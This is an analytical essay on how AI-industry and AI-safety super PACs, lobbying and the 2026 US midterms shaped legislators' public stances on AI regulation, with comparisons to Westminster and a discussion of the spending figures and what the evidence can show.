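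Attack advertising could keep a worried legislator quiet in the same way. Suppose a super PAC can afford 12 large attack campaigns and picks its targets at random from the House members who call for AI regulation. One worried representative thinks such a campaign would give her a 20 percent chance of losing her seat, and she would accept a 2 percent risk to say what she thinks. She will speak only if her chance of becoming a target is 10 percent or less, which requires at least 120 members, including her, to call for regulation. Even if 120 members were in her position, all of them might stay quiet because each would speak only if she expected the others to.

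Suppose the super PAC loses some expensive races, and she halves her estimate of how much an attack would hurt her. Sixty speakers would then be enough. Dozens of members might start warning about AI that winter even though none of them had learned anything new about it.

Kuran thought that silence could eventually change beliefs too. If pressure stops everyone from voicing the arguments for worrying about AI, newly elected members never hear them and may worry less as a result.

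Retirements are one way to tell whether pressure has changed a legislator's beliefs or only what she says. Once a member announces that she won't run again, she has no reason to fear attack advertising. If fear was keeping her quiet, she should say more about AI after the announcement, but if lobbyists had convinced her that the danger was exaggerated, she shouldn't. The test is imperfect because a retiring member who hopes for a job at an AI company has a new reason to keep quiet.

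### The case against regulation

A legislator may also oppose AI rules because she finds the arguments against them convincing. People who make these arguments expect AI to bring abundance, so they think delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have found sooner. They also expect rules to protect the largest companies. If a required safety audit costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion will spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a startup with revenue of $10 million will spend half.

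The industry mainly asks for one national set of rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports its argument that 50 different state regimes would slow development and give China an edge. People who hold this view see safety as a reason to go faster, because they would rather have the most powerful systems in American hands than under the Chinese government's control.

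Each of these arguments has a reply. A law can exempt small developers, which would remove much of the advantage to big companies. The China argument depends on whether China would also slow down, and on whether anyone could control the systems the race produces. If nobody could, building them first wouldn't help much.

Not all opponents of regulation think the danger is unreal. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans in Congress who trusted the technology but not the companies, and who dismissed September's warnings as a money grab. By contrast, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, objects to a remedy, on grounds that even someone terrified of AI could accept. An article on the website of Encode, an AI safety group, quotes his view that requiring government approval before release would create "a false sense of security", because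 laboratory tests can reveal only so much about a technology with so many uses.

Opponents of regulation who doubt the danger should respond to evidence differently from those who accept it. If a model escaped and did serious damage, a doubter might come to support regulation. Someone who already accepted the danger, but feared China more, might instead want American companies to move faster. An agreement with China would be more likely to change her mind. The two groups aren't always distinct, because disliking a remedy can lead people to doubt the danger, an effect called solution aversion.

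### Super PACs on both sides

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. One arm of the network supports Democrats and another supports Republicans. Its stated mission is to oppose policies that hold back AI or help China, and "those who support that agenda" (quoted in Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

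The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires frontier AI companies to publish assessments of catastrophic risks. The network's leaders told TechCrunch that bills like it threaten American competitiveness and national security (*a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*).

The advertisements instead accused Bores of helping immigration officers deport people, because he had once worked for the software company Palantir, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article critical of the network. An advertisement about deportations can't persuade voters that AI is safe, but it can show other politicians what might happen to them. An observer told Fortune (2026) that the strategies of such groups are partly meant to send that signal.

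*The Influence Machine* also relays a claim that advisers in Washington were telling members of Congress not to take positions in favor of AI safety. This is the most direct evidence that the threat was keeping people quiet, but it is weak because it comes from unnamed contacts through an online forum post, and the people passing it on favor regulation.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Lasher didn't attract the same attacks (WYSU, 2026). An ambitious politician could conclude that it is safe to support an AI law but dangerous to write one. If enough politicians concluded this, a legislature might stop producing serious AI bills even though its members' beliefs hadn't changed and most of them would have voted for one.

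Others may have concluded that the threat was empty. According to an article on Encode's website, Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher wants to halt new data centers. The same week, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, won after defying White House pressure over his own AI bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

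Legislators also face pressure from the other direction. Public First, a network that supports stronger safeguards, also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit $40 million on the condition that the money not go toward elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Leading the Future started with enough money for about 12 such campaigns at $8.1 million each.

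Some of the pro-industry money was meant to influence voters directly. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, had a marketing agency offer social media personalities $5,000 a video to talk about AI and China without telling viewers who was paying. Such a campaign could change beliefs, although polls taken months later still found large majorities in favor of regulation.

### Why the spending totals differ

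Published totals for the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million. The largest comes from the technology writer Molly White, who tracks political spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives the smallest, and Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* cites a Washington Post figure in between. They count different things:

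| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| $185 million | Money that major AI players steered into campaigns | Gadget Review |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs in federal filings as of November 6 | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in primaries | Sledge |

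White attributes $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, which leaves $80 million for AI. That almost exactly matches Stan's figure, which also comes from White's tracker. Gage uses a different tracker, and the gap between the two trackers may come partly from incomplete records. For example, federal filings showed pro-industry groups spending $3.2 million on the Senate race in South Carolina, while press reports said $4.8 million.

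Totals for money raised can also be misleading. In one quarter, Leading the Future transferred $20 million to its two party arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding up what all three organizations received would count that money twice.

In Gage's total, groups that favor AI safety or want to curb the industry's power spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million spent by pro-industry groups. But spending isn't a good measure of fear, because a super PAC can frighten people with money it hasn't spent. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank.

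### Who meets British ministers

British companies can't threaten legislators with super PACs, but they do meet ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted these meetings using official disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025. They found that industry was represented 8.7 times as often as everyone else in the technology department's meetings about AI. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had 37 meetings there. Everyone outside the industry had 28 combined, none of them with ControlAI.

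Their ties to ControlAI gave them a reason to want the industry to look dominant, and no independent count appears to exist. Their published figures are also inconsistent. Twenty-eight meetings outside the industry and a ratio of 8.7 to 1 imply a total of about 272, but they give the department's total as 314.

Even if the ratio is right, it doesn't show that ministers hear almost nothing about the danger. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and that the disclosures leave out informal conversations and meetings with advisers. The disclosures also leave out what ministers hear from their own staff, including researchers at the government's AI Security Institute.

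Companies do not always play down the risk. When Andy Burnham proposed independent checks on AI developers in November 2026, he cited his conversations with AI companies as one reason. Companies that meet ministers can give them information, which can lead ministers to believe the risk is higher or lower than they had thought.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The clearest case of the industry failing to get what it wanted came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI regulation from a tax and spending bill, only hours before passing the bill. States that regulated AI despite the ban would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Many people saw the ban as a win for AI companies, according to the Cobb County Courier, but state attorneys general and legislators from both parties joined Republican governors in opposing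 it.

The margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the ban. Ted Cruz had championed it but voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Once a proposal is certain to lose, its supporters gain nothing by voting for it and may annoy their constituents. So some senators may have falsified their preferences in this vote by hiding opposition to state regulation, rather than support for it.

The vote is also weak evidence about belief in AI risk. A senator who thought extinction was absurd could have voted to protect children from chatbots, musicians from imitation or her state's right to make its own laws. One who feared superintelligence might have voted the other way because she wanted one strict federal law instead of 50 weak state laws. The vote does show that lobbying by a rich industry wasn't enough when governors and voters were on the other side. In a poll that April, 66 percent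 of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

Leading the Future launched the month after the vote, so it isn't evidence of whether the threat of the group's spending works. Senators would have had more to fear in any later vote.

### The 2026 midterms

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won in November 2026. Leading the Future's candidates won in safe seats, but it lost the competitive race in which it had invested the most. It had supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Gage says the network also lost competitive races in Montana and North Carolina, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks South Carolina was the only competitive race it entered.

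Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts," and its leader, Brad Carson, said the group had shown its might. Leading the Future said it was committed for several elections and pointed to 2028. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

But the candidates' parties explain the results better than their backers do. These are the general election races that Gage names for the two networks, leaving out the safe seats that Leading the Future won:

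| Network | Its Democrats | Its Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

If voters had been choosing between regulation and the industry, the table's two rows would differ, but only its columns do. In Florida's 25th district, the networks supported opposing candidates, and Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the industry, won. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so almost any group that backed Democrats would have looked persuasive.

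Safe seats make win rates even less informative. According to White, Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed that about 92 percent of its candidates had won. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its win rate by giving money to candidates who would have won anyway, though those candidates may still be grateful for the support.

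Opposition to data centers makes the results even harder to interpret. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more said the same of corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). The poll result does not separate voters who were angry about electricity bills from those who were afraid of extinction.

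Lasher and Bores both supported AI regulation, so voters who chose Lasher in the New York primary weren't necessarily rejecting it. Lasher had also been the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. The race therefore provides little evidence of whether the attacks on Bores worked, let alone of what voters believed about AI.

Politicians may still draw conclusions from the election results that the evidence doesn't justify. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear pro-industry groups less and, in early 2027, to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act. If he is right, the elections will have made it politically safer to support regulation, even though the results didn't show that voters wanted it.

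### Westminster and Washington

One campaigner in Westminster saw little difference between the parties on AI risk. ControlAI's supporters there include John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Desmond Swayne, a Conservative. Both co-sponsored the amendment on emergency shutdowns. In Washington, members of both parties have also sponsored AI bills, but the parties' leaders split over the warnings in September.

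Super PACs explain only part of the difference. Britain limits what outside groups can spend before a general election and bans political advertising on television, so MPs have less to fear from a hostile company. But they also have less power to do anything a company would object to, because the government usually controls what becomes law. That gives the industry more reason to lobby ministers than backbenchers. Many of ControlAI's supporters are also peers, who don't face elections.

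The China argument is also weaker in Britain, because Britain isn't leading the race. No British party leader has been as hostile to the warnings as Donald Trump was in September. An MP can therefore sign a statement on superintelligence without defying her party leader or seeming to help a rival country. If American legislators had the same freedom, more Republicans might speak up, but we can't tell how many from this comparison, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

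### Belief, silence or priorities

The best evidence that lobbying changed legislators' beliefs comes from 2024. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House task force on AI, told Politico that his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). Todd Young, a Republican senator, also thought that people became more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about AI models.

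Obernolte was describing other people's beliefs, though, and colleagues who knew he opposed licensing may have told him what he wanted to hear. Some may also have learned that the models of 2024 couldn't do much of what people feared. Obernolte later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, whose audits and reports are a much lighter remedy than licensing. He could have done so without changing his mind about the danger or about licensing.

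There is more evidence that legislators stay silent, but the cause is unclear. A January 2026 post used an AI model to search for legislators' statements and found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total (*What Washington says about AGI* (2026)). Some may have feared attack advertising, but Leading the Future was only five months old at the time, and members had been quiet about AI long before it was founded. Many had probably never thought much about AI.

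Changed priorities are easier to see than changed beliefs. In November 2026, a Democratic group began looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches. Politicians can give an issue higher priority because it wins votes, whatever they think the chance of catastrophe is.

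Pressure against regulation has probably affected which politicians lead on AI and how much they say about it more than what they believe. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody has asked legislators the same questions in private before and after a threat. The new Congress may provide better evidence. If members who had long been quiet begin to warn about extinction in January, without a new incident or a signal from their party's leaders, many of them were probably worried already.
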